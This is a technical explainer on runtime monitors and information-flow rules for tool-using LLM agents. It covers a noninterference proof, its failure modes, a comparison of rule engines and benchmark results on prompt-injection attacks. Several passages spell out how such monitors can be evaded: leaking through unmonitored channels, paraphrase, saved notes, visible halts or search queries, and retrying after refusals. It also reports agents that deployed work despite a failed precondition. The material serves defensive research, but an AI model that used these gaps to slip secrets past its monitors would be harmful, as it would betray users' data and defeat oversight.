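ADEPT-50 could attach the high-water mark to a new file and let the job continue, because its access rules would then keep users with lower clearances from opening the file. Labeling an email secret would not stop an outsider from reading it, because the message leaves the system. The gateway has to refuse to send it, so the high-water mark becomes a ban on later emails.

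An even simpler policy, one of those that Palumbo and colleagues tested, gives the agent one clearance level for the whole run. The agent may read only files at or below that level and write only to recipients at or above it. The monitor does not have to store anything, but an agent cleared to read the diary can never email an outsider, even before it opens the diary. The order rule allows emails until the first secret read.

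### What the order rule guarantees

Two runs of the same agent can have the same user request, public data and random choices by the model, and differ only in the secret. For example, the diary might show that the user is busy on Friday in one run and free in the other.

- *Up to the first secret read.* Both runs start with the same context. While the contexts are the same, the model proposes the same call in both runs, and the monitor makes the same decision because it has recorded the same events. If the call is not a secret read, the tool returns the same result, so the contexts remain the same. By induction, the two runs are identical until the agent calls a secret source, which it does at the same point in both.
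- *After the first secret read.* The contexts may now differ, and the agent may behave differently in the two runs. But the monitor blocks every send to an outsider in both, so the outsider receives nothing more in either run.

The outsider therefore sees the same thing in both runs. If the agent never reads a secret, the runs are identical throughout. The order rule thus guarantees noninterference under the stated assumptions.

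The proof makes no assumption about how the model uses its context, so it also covers a model that follows an attacker's instructions. The outsider also can't infer anything about the diary from silence, because the silence starts at the same point whatever the diary contains. By contrast, a label monitor with the no-sensitive-upgrade rule may halt a program for one value of the secret and let it finish for another.

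### Where the proof can fail

The guarantee depends on several assumptions about the agent and the system around it.

**The secret does not affect the random choices.** Two real runs rarely make the same random choices, but the proof needs only that the choices are independent of the secret. It then applies to each possible sequence of choices r separately. If view(d, r) is what the outsider sees when the diary is d, then for any two diaries d₁ and d₂ and any possible view v,

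Pr(view(d₁, r) = v) = Pr(view(d₂, r) = v).

Suppose instead that a developer seeds the model's random number generator with a number computed from the user's files. The model might then propose different emails in the two runs before it has read anything, so the first part of the proof fails.

The probabilistic noninterference that Garby and colleagues proved allows small differences for programs that may not finish. The distance between the distributions of what an observer sees with two different secrets is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. For instance, if a program fails to finish 2 per cent of the time with one secret and 4 per cent with another, the distributions are at most 0.03 apart. (The distance is half the sum of the differences in probability over all outcomes.)

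**The monitor recognizes every secret source.** Suppose the agent has a tool called `find_free_slot`, which the policy's author classes as harmless because it returns only times. Those times depend on the user's calendar, so the two runs may receive different results while the monitor still allows emails. This also breaks the first part of the proof. If the user pastes a page of the diary into the request, the request is a secret source too, and the contexts differ from the start.

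**The monitor recognizes every outgoing channel.** If it misses one, the agent can still send information through that channel after reading the secret, and the second part of the proof fails. *RTBAS* (2025) warns about tools whose side effects do not match the information-flow policy. For example, a `set_status` tool might seem to change only a setting in the user's account. If the status is public, an agent that has read the diary can use it to reveal that the user is away.

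The automaton starts in the state "no file read", which is correct only if the context contains no secrets when the run begins. Many agents save notes from one run to the next. On Monday, an agent might read the diary and save the note "busy on Friday". On Tuesday, it loads the note and emails a stranger without reading any private files, so the automaton allows the email. The induction compares two runs whose private files differ, and it fails at its first step because the saved notes can make their starting contexts differ too.

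*SPA* (2026), a system for agents that persist across queries, addresses this by starting each check with the labels of the stored data. A gateway with an order rule could do the same by treating saved notes as a secret source if the agent wrote them after reading secret data.

Clearing the agent's context may also make a run clean again. Garby and colleagues' language has a `clear` command that empties the conversation. The empty conversation gets the label of the branch in which the program cleared it, so it may still be labelled secret. To see why this is necessary, suppose the agent clears its context only if the diary shows that Friday is free, and the monitor then allows emails again. Anyone who receives an email learns that Friday is free. A safer design would clear the context and any notes the agent has written at a fixed time each night.

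**The second part of the proof assumes that the outsider cannot see the halt.** After reading the diary, the agent might attempt a forbidden email only if the user is busy on Friday. If the monitor halts the agent and the agent's public web page then shows "offline", the outsider learns that the user is busy, and this part of the proof fails.

One visible halt reveals at most one bit, but automatic restarts, like the retry loop around CaMeL, can reveal more. For example, if the agent starts each run by visiting the outsider's website, the outsider can count the restarts. The monitor could instead refuse the email and let the agent continue with its other work. This avoids the leak as long as nobody outside can observe the refusal or its effects.

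### Which harmless emails does the rule block?

Suppose the user asks the agent to check what is in the calendar this week and to send a plumber the address of the house. The agent attempts:

`read_calendar("this week")`; `send_email("plumber", "The address is 12 Mill Lane")`

The monitor blocks the email even though the address came from the user's request and the agent would have sent the same message whatever the calendar contained. The agent satisfies noninterference without any monitor, so blocking its email violates transparency.

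Schneider notes in a footnote that execution monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a policy that "implies, but is not equivalent to, the absence of information flow". Given the assumptions above, an agent that obeys the order rule leaks nothing to outsiders, but an agent that breaks it does not necessarily leak anything.

The rule becomes more restrictive as a run gets longer, because the context label never falls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that this label can quickly become too restrictive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the extreme case label explosion, where every piece of data ends up with every label. That paper suggests soft labels instead, which estimate how much information an output carries about each input. Such an estimate could allow the email to the plumber, but it would not prove that the email is independent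 of the calendar.

Palumbo and colleagues' results on AgentDojo give some idea of how much an information-flow policy can reduce task completion. When there was no attack, agents completed 83.7 per cent of tasks with a prompt that repeated the user's request and no enforcement. Adding an information-flow policy reduced this to 33.2 per cent. A more selective policy, based on where the inputs to each call came from, allowed 62.5 per cent and reduced successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. The two policies gave similar protection. However, AgentDojo tests attacks that plant instructions, so these figures do not directly measure how much a rule that protects only secrets would reduce task completion.

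Some needless blocking can be avoided when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent reads the diary while another, which has received nothing from the first, emails the plumber. In a single log of all events, the email comes after the secret read, so a rule based on the log would block it. FORGE instead uses a *happens-before* relation, adapted from Leslie Lamport's work on distributed systems. One event happens before another if it could have influenced it, either because the same agent produced both in that order or because a message or tool result carried information from one to the other. The second agent can therefore email the plumber until it receives a message that depends on the diary. The proof still holds for this version of the rule because the second agent's context is the same in both runs until such a message arrives.

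For a single agent, no rule can let a halting monitor allow some emails to outsiders after a secret read and still prevent leaks by every possible agent. Suppose the monitor allows at least one run in which such an email follows a secret read, and let d be the diary in that run. An agent could make exactly the same calls when the diary is d, and stop immediately after the secret read when it is anything else. The monitor allows both runs, but the outsider receives the email only when the diary is d, so receiving it reveals what the diary contains.

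This argument assumes that the outsider can eventually tell that no email is coming. If the outsider can never tell silence from delay, the monitor could also allow one fixed message after the read. Otherwise, the agent can gain more freedom only if the system keeps the secret out of the agent's context, as CaMeL and FIDES do, or if the monitor has information about the agent beyond its tool calls.

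### What weaker rules still protect

Developers may prefer a weaker rule that lets an agent send some emails after it reads a secret. By the argument above, any such rule allows some agent to leak the secret. The table gives an example for each of four rules, which apply only to emails to outsiders.

| Rule | A leak that the rule allows |
|---|---|
| No email after a secret read without the user's approval | The agent proposes "The 9.15 is direct" only if Friday is free, and the user approves it |
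| No email within ten calls of a secret read | The agent uses a calculator ten times and then emails the diary entry |
| No email that repeats text from a secret source | The agent writes "Friday is no good" when the diary says "dentist, all day" |
| No email after the agent has read both a secret and untrusted text | The agent reads only the diary and mentions the dentist by mistake |

When a tool call would violate the information-flow policy, RTBAS first tries to avoid the violation. A component called the screener selects the relevant parts of the conversation, and the model generates the call again with the rest removed. If the new call would still violate the policy, RTBAS asks the user to confirm it. For the email to the plumber, the screener could remove the calendar from the context, so the new text could not quote it. But if the screener reads the calendar to make its selection,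 the selection may still depend on the secret.

With an approval rule, the outsider learns nothing about the secret until the user approves the first email after the read. The user can stop an email that obviously reveals the diary. But in the train example, the user sees an ordinary message and cannot tell that the agent would have sent nothing if the diary had been different. Costa and colleagues also warn that frequent confirmation requests can lead to fatigue, so users may approve messages without checking them carefully.

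The user could instead approve the exact text and recipient before the agent reads the diary. The wording then cannot depend on the diary, but the agent may still decide after reading it whether to send the email. If the user approves n different emails and the agent may send at most one, the outsider can learn up to log₂(n + 1) bits from the choice (two bits for three emails), and possibly more from its timing. If the gateway sends an approved email before the agent reads the diary, the email reveals nothing about the diary and complies with the original order rule.

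If the monitor blocks emails only for a limited time after the agent reads the diary, the diary can still be in the agent's context when the block ends. The contexts of the two runs may then still differ, and the monitor no longer blocks emails. A time window can therefore restore the guarantee only if the system also clears the context and any notes the agent made, at a time that does not depend on the secret. A deadline makes more sense when the information becomes public, as when a company announces its results at noon. Reading the results after noon is no longer a secret read, and an agent that read them earlier can no longer leak them.

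Comparing the text of an email with the diary can catch a copied password or paragraph, but it can't catch a short answer in different words. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) contrasts classifiers that inspect only the outgoing text with a checker that receives all the records the agent may have used. The checker can detect paraphrases, selective deletions and coded references that a text comparison would miss. Matching can also block harmless emails. If the diary mentions Leeds, a strict match might block an email about the Leeds train even though the user named the city in the request.

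**Secret and untrusted data together.** A monitor can block email once the agent has read both secret and untrusted data, which Palumbo and colleagues call a toxic-flow policy. This does not provide noninterference, because an agent that has read only secrets may still email them to anyone. But any email the agent sends after reading a secret must come before it reads untrusted text, so instructions planted on a web page cannot influence what it tells outsiders about the diary, provided that the monitor recognizes the page as untrusted.

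Palumbo and colleagues tested the toxic-flow policy with GPT-4.1-mini on a document containing planted instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. When the only defense was a prompt telling the agent not to leak data, the attack succeeded in all five trials. With the policy in place, the attack failed in all five, and the agent still completed the harmless version of the task every time. This was a small test of one attack, and the harmless task involved an email to someone inside the organization, which the policy always allows.

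## How do current rule engines for agents state and check order rules?

Since 2025, researchers and companies have published several rule engines that sit between an agent and its tools. In some engines, a rule can refer only to the call the agent is proposing. In others, it can also refer to earlier calls, and in the most expressive languages it can compare the data in those calls. The rule "no outside email after a private file read" illustrates the difference. As used here, it means that the agent may email the user at any time but may not email anyone else after reading a private file.

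### Rules about the proposed call

The simplest engines check each call's name and arguments. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Progent as an engine of this kind, which turns a policy into a list of permitted calls. No such list can express the order rule, because the same `send_email` call is allowed before the read but not after it. The developer has to either permit or ban outside email for the whole run.

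In AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in 2025, each rule has a trigger, predicates and an action to take if the predicates hold. Consider an order rule that forbids an agent to email anyone but the user after it has read a private file. The trigger would be a `send_email` call. The predicates would test that the recipient is not the user and that the agent has read a private file, and the action would be to stop the call.

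Whether this works depends on the predicate about the file. According to Li and colleagues, AgentSpec evaluates a rule when the agent proposes the trigger action, and the decision cannot use evidence from elsewhere in the trace. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, say AgentSpec has some rules that take history into account. They add that a developer can often write code that remembers earlier events, but they object that every application needs its own, which makes the policies hard to audit and reuse. Here the code would need to store only one bit, as in the automaton for "No Send after FileRead". Checking the rule when the agent proposes an email is enough, since no other call can break it.

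### The order rule in five languages

Other engines keep the history themselves. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes Invariant Guardrails, an open-source gateway from Invariant Labs, as matching patterns over the trace, such as one call followed by another. The paper also says the gateway has no formal semantics and does not check for conflicting rules.

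Their own engine, ContrAgent, uses a temporal logic for finite traces. Each of its contracts pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee about the agent, and the order rule needs only the guarantee. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which has its own small rule language. Li and colleagues' engine, VIGIL, also has its own. Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly, an existing monitor for a first-order temporal logic that can also express lengths of time.

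In these languages, the order rule comes out as follows:

| Engine | No outside email after a private file read |
|---|---|
| Invariant Guardrails | a pattern that matches a private read and a later email to an outsider |
| ContrAgent | G(Call(read_private_file) → G ¬(Call(send_email) ∧ ¬ArgHas(send_email, to, "user"))) |
| Agent-C | ¬Seq(read_private_file(file = f), True, send_email(to = r), r != "user") |
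| VIGIL | □¬((a ∈ {send_email}) ∧ ¬(to ∈ {"user"}) ∧ ◇⁻(a ∈ {read_private_file})) |
| MonPoly | outside_send(r) ∧ ◆private_read() |

In ContrAgent's formula, G means "from this point on", so a private read starts a ban that lasts for the rest of the run. The VIGIL and MonPoly formulas work backward from the email, using ◇⁻ and ◆ respectively to mean "at some earlier point in the run". The MonPoly formula is not negated because it describes the violation that the monitor should report.

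In Agent-C, a rule against emailing outsiders after reading private data can be written as the negation of `Seq`, which is true if the first call occurs and the second comes later. Negating the predicate `After` would give the wrong rule. `After` requires an outside email to follow every private read, so its negation requires only one read with no such email after it. An agent that read the diary, emailed a stranger and then opened another private file would satisfy that negation, even though it had sent a forbidden email.

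Even a correct logic does not guarantee that a formula matches its description. Xiao and colleagues give a formula for the rule that an agent needs a fresh confirmation to send anything after it has read untrusted content:

(¬Call(s) U Call(k)) ∨ G ¬Call(s)

Here s is the send, k is the confirmation and U means "until". The formula does not mention the read. It demands a confirmation before the first send even if the agent has read nothing untrusted, and a confirmation that came before the read satisfies it. A closer translation, with u for the untrusted read, would be

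G(Call(u) → ((¬Call(s) U Call(k)) ∨ G ¬Call(s))).

### How the engines reach a verdict

Suppose the agent searches the web, reads the diary and proposes an email to a stranger.

ContrAgent keeps a formula for what the rest of the run must satisfy. The search leaves this formula unchanged, and the read adds the requirement "no outside email from now on". When the agent proposes sending the email, the formula simplifies to false, so ContrAgent blocks the call.

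VIGIL instead writes the trace as a list of facts, with the proposed email as the third event, and turns the rule into one condition per event. The email's condition is that either it goes to the user or no earlier event is a private read. Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, then finds that the facts contradict this condition. Z3 also returns a smallest set of conditions that conflicts with the facts, which VIGIL uses to identify the email as the offending call.

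Agent-C uses the same solver but checks whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rules. If the agent has read private data and then sent an email to an outside address, no continuation can satisfy them.

All three give the same verdict on this rule as the two-state automaton. The more elaborate methods are useful for other rules, but they can be slower. ContrAgent adds 0.16 milliseconds per call in a test on AgentDojo. VIGIL takes 4.38 seconds per run on average, including 0.27 seconds for the solver's check. Most of the rest is the time a language model takes to translate written instructions into rules, which a developer could store and reuse.

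VIGIL and MonPoly can also express order rules that need more than a record of which events have occurred. VIGIL's `until` form forbids an event after a trigger until some other event intervenes. With it, one can require the user's approval after every edit to a draft and before the agent sends it, which is the rule that defeats a shallow history automaton. In MonPoly, the formula

export(o) ∧ ¬◆[0,24] consent(o)

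reports any export of o without consent in the previous 24 hours. A monitor could enforce this rule, because only the export can break it.

### Comparing data across calls

Some rules depend on the contents of earlier calls as well as their order. In a retail example from Kamath and colleagues, an agent may look up an order only after it has identified the customer. A rule that checked only the sequence of calls would let a customer identify themselves and then ask about somebody else's order. The Agent-C rule therefore has three further conditions: the earlier identification succeeded, the order exists, and the order belongs to the customer whose ID the identification returned.

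Agent-C gets the owner's ID from the shop's database, because earlier calls might not have returned it. Each tool's developers supply functions that read the tool's stored data without changing it, and Agent-C runs the relevant ones just before a call. Its events therefore include this data as well as the messages between the agent and its tools. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data between the read and the call.

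Li and colleagues describe VIGIL's rules as covering forbidden data flows, which sounds closer to information flow. What the language offers is a variable that ties an argument of one call to an argument of another. Their main example comes from software that finds moving objects in dashcam video. An agent estimates the camera's own motion, M, and uses M to correct the images. The instructions require it to validate M first:

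prec(warp ∧ (transform = x), validate ∧ (target = x))

The form `prec` allows the first event only if the second has already happened. Both events share x, so validating a different file does not count. In the recorded run, the agent validated only the final result, so VIGIL flags the step that used M as the violation.

A "data flow" in such a rule is a pair of calls with equal argument values. VIGIL can also test a call's output, but only against a fixed text pattern, because the variable x can stand only for an argument. Suppose a rule forbids the agent to attach a file x to an outside email after opening x. If the agent opens `diary.txt`, copies it to `notes.txt` and attaches the copy, the rule does not apply because the file names differ.

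Similarly, ContrAgent's provenance test for AgentDojo does not track information that the model has rewritten, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. The test treats a recipient as untrusted if the address, or a domain within it, appears in a tool's output but not in the user's request. This catches an address that the agent copied from a malicious web page.

Comparing values also misses paraphrases such as "Friday is no good". In Invariant Guardrails, a pattern that matches one call followed by another checks only the order of the calls, even if a developer calls it a flow from the diary to the email. To prevent leaks through paraphrase, the developer still needs the order rule or a system such as CaMeL or FIDES.

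### What happens when a call breaks a rule?

ContrAgent checks the call before the tool runs. By default, it blocks a call that violates a contract, but the contract can instead specify redirecting the agent to a safe alternative or passing the decision to a human. The agent receives a message that identifies the contract and, where possible, suggests what to do next, such as calling `check_policy` before issuing a refund.

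VIGIL denies the call and returns the event that broke the rule. The operator then chooses to end the run, ask the user for approval, or restore the agent's workspace to an earlier state and let the agent make a new plan. Restoring the workspace does not recall emails the agent has already sent.

When Agent-C rejects a call, it makes the model generate another. If Agent-C has access to the probabilities of the model's next words, it can discard the rejected call and resume generation from the point where the call began. Commercial providers do not expose enough of these probabilities, so Agent-C sends their models the whole prompt again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it puts an error message into the model's context and lets the agent continue.

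Regeneration can help an honest agent find a permitted way to finish its task. It also gives a compromised agent more chances to find a gap in the rules. For example, if the rule covers only `send_email`, the agent could put the diary entry in a web search query.

### Which rules can the engines enforce, and which can they only check?

Li and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both cite Schneider's result that a halting monitor enforces safety properties. Li and colleagues call VIGIL's rules "finite-trace safety properties" and include response rules among them. But a response rule such as "an email must follow every web search" is not a safety property.

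Three of VIGIL's six standard forms express safety properties: a ban, a precondition, and a ban that lasts until some event. The other three require something to happen later. One of these limits how many events can occur before the response, but it is still not a safety property, just as the rule that every program must release its resources within ten steps is not.

VIGIL does less than the description suggests. It blocks calls that break bans and preconditions, but it checks the remaining obligations when the run ends, after the searches have taken effect. The mechanism therefore stays within Schneider's limit, although the label "safety" does not fit the whole language.

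Xiao and colleagues prove that ContrAgent's live verdict matches its verdict on the completed trace when the guarantee is a safety property and the contract's assumption holds. They also state that no finite prefix can refute a guarantee such as "a confirmation must eventually follow every refund". At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any unfinished obligation and records a violation if the agent still does not act.

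The proof applies to exact verdicts, but the implementation can report a violation late. ContrAgent detects a permanent violation only when its remaining formula simplifies to false. If two requirements contradict each other and the simplifier misses it, the call that made compliance impossible can take effect before ContrAgent reports anything. The order rule avoids this problem because an outside email after the read makes its formula false immediately.

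Kamath and colleagues define a trace as compliant if some continuation of it would satisfy every rule, and they prove that a compliant trace remains compliant after Agent-C adds a call. Checking that such a continuation exists is the test a halting monitor needs for a safety property. Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver finds one, so it may reject a harmless call when the solver gives up, but it does not let a forbidden call through.

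Agent-C also accepts rules such as "close every file after opening it". Its theorem about completed runs covers only runs that end in a state called safe. If the model stops with a file still open, the run ends in an error state. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the agent will close the file, and no halting monitor could guarantee this. None of the three engines holds back a call until a later call makes it valid, as an edit automaton would.

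### How well did the engines work in tests?

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where a language model plays a customer talking to an agent that can access a shop's or airline's database. They used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Conformance with the policy rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 83.7 to 100 per cent with GPT-5.

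The theorem predicts perfect conformance if the formal rules capture the written policy, so it is more informative to ask whether the agent remained useful. The share of tasks that it completed while obeying the policy rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent with GPT-5. Part of this gain may come from the measure itself, which excludes tasks that an unrestricted agent completes by breaking a rule.

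With open-weight models, average conformance was 37.79 per cent without a guardrail, 82.27 per cent with AgentSpec and 100 per cent with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so the comparison also depends on how well they translated the policy into that competing language.

Xiao and colleagues ran their main live test on SOPBench, which covers seven customer-service domains, with 40 tasks in each and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Some tasks ask for things the operating procedure permits, and others for things it forbids.

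| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| The procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model that judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompt's block rate fell to 45 per cent, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent of the forbidden tasks. With ContrAgent, the weaker agent completed 68 per cent of the permitted tasks, fewer than the stronger one. On 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken a procedure, the library detected 75.1 per cent of the violations. Xiao and colleagues attribute the undetected violations to missing contracts, since correcting the most influential input to the rules raised detection by only 0.3 percentage points.

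In a test on AgentDojo recordings from 22 models, ContrAgent's provenance rule reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent. The rule identified legitimate recipients from the benchmark's reference solution for each task, which a monitor in ordinary use would not have. Most of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call, for example those that only changed what the agent told the user.

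VIGIL's main test also used completed runs. Li and colleagues collected 152 runs of agents following *skills*, which are packages of instructions and tools for particular kinds of work. They labeled 72 as violating a skill's instructions and 80 as harmless.

| System | Violations detected, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| A language model that judges the whole trace | 48 | 5 |
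| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The selection of runs favors an engine that works on traces, because Li and colleagues kept a run as a violation only if they could identify both the broken rule and the responsible events in the trace. They approximated each rule in AgentSpec and Progent as closely as those languages allow. On AgentDojo, where most violations are visible in a single call, VIGIL detected 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and AgentSpec detected 290 with 41.

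In one of the remaining errors, VIGIL missed a script that deleted a file without the required integrity check. Everything happened inside one call, so mediation was not complete at the level of detail the rule needed. In another, VIGIL raised a false alarm because the language model that drafts the rules had turned a restriction on bulk calendar changes into a restriction on all calendar changes, and the solver enforced the rule as written.

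Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 runs with skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, replacing outside commands with stand-ins that only recorded the call. They confirmed 34 of the 44 alarms. In one run, the Databricks instructions required the agent to stop unless a program was recent enough. The version check did not confirm this, but the agent deployed its work anyway. Checking this precondition requires looking at more than one call, and a monitor that can halt the agent can enforce it.

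### Five approval rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues asked how much temporal rules can achieve on the recordings that existing benchmarks provide. They wrote five rules that require approval before a risky action. The risky actions are deleting something, disabling a protection, committing money, sending information out, and changing a setting or operating a device. A violation of each rule has the form

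risky(a) ∧ ¬◆approved(a),

which means that the agent takes a risky action with no earlier approval. At this level the monitor ignores the details of the call, so an approval of any earlier action in the run counts.

They replayed three sets of recorded runs. STAC is a collection of attacks in which a series of innocent-looking calls leads to a harmful one. The AgentDojo runs are from GPT-4o without a defense.

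| Recorded runs | Runs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

On AgentDojo, the rules do not test order, although they look like order rules. Each run has only one user message, at the start, and none of the benchmark's 68 tools records an approval. So ¬◆approved(a) is always true, and the formula reduces to risky(a). A list of forbidden verbs would give the same result. Only 6 of the 483 chains in STAC contain a call that looks like an approval.

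In AgentDojo's banking tasks, both users and attackers ask the agent to make payments, which explains the false alarms. The rules flagged 97.4 per cent of successful banking attacks and 79.2 per cent of harmless banking runs.

Three monitors with different implementations, one of them with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged the same 347 STAC chains as Kekatos and colleagues' own program. This agreement is good evidence that the monitors evaluated the formula correctly, but not that the events had the right names. An early version of the study recognized approvals by looking for strings such as "ack", for "acknowledge", in tool names, so it counted every call to `invite_user_to_slack` as an approval. The rules then flagged nothing for the rest of the run. After the researchers corrected this error, detection in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3 to 63.9 per cent.

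Approval rules could be more useful on recordings in which users have a chance to approve something. Of 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, whose policy requires the agent to ask before changing anything, 52.5 per cent contain the user's permission before the change. But τ-bench does not label attacks, so it cannot show how many the rules would detect.

A rule that compares data already helps on AgentDojo. Kekatos and colleagues tested one that flags a payment only if its recipient has not appeared as a sender or recipient in the user's earlier account records:

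transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆known_payee(p)

Compared with flagging every payment, this rule reduced false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44.0 to 24.0 per cent, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. Such a rule is reliable only if the system prevents attackers from altering the recorded provenance.

In recordings of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks, one of the five approval rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 1,012 cases and only at that call in 342. In the other 577, none did. A live monitor could have blocked the flagged calls, but the recordings cannot show whether that would have prevented the attacks. The agent might have given up, or it might have reached the attacker's goal through a tool that none of the rules covered. Some of the early alarms may also concern a payment that the user wanted.

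The same uncertainty applies to the harmless runs, because a user might have approved the flagged action and let the task continue. Measuring these effects requires an agent that can respond to a refusal, as in the live tests of Agent-C on τ-bench and ContrAgent on SOPBench.
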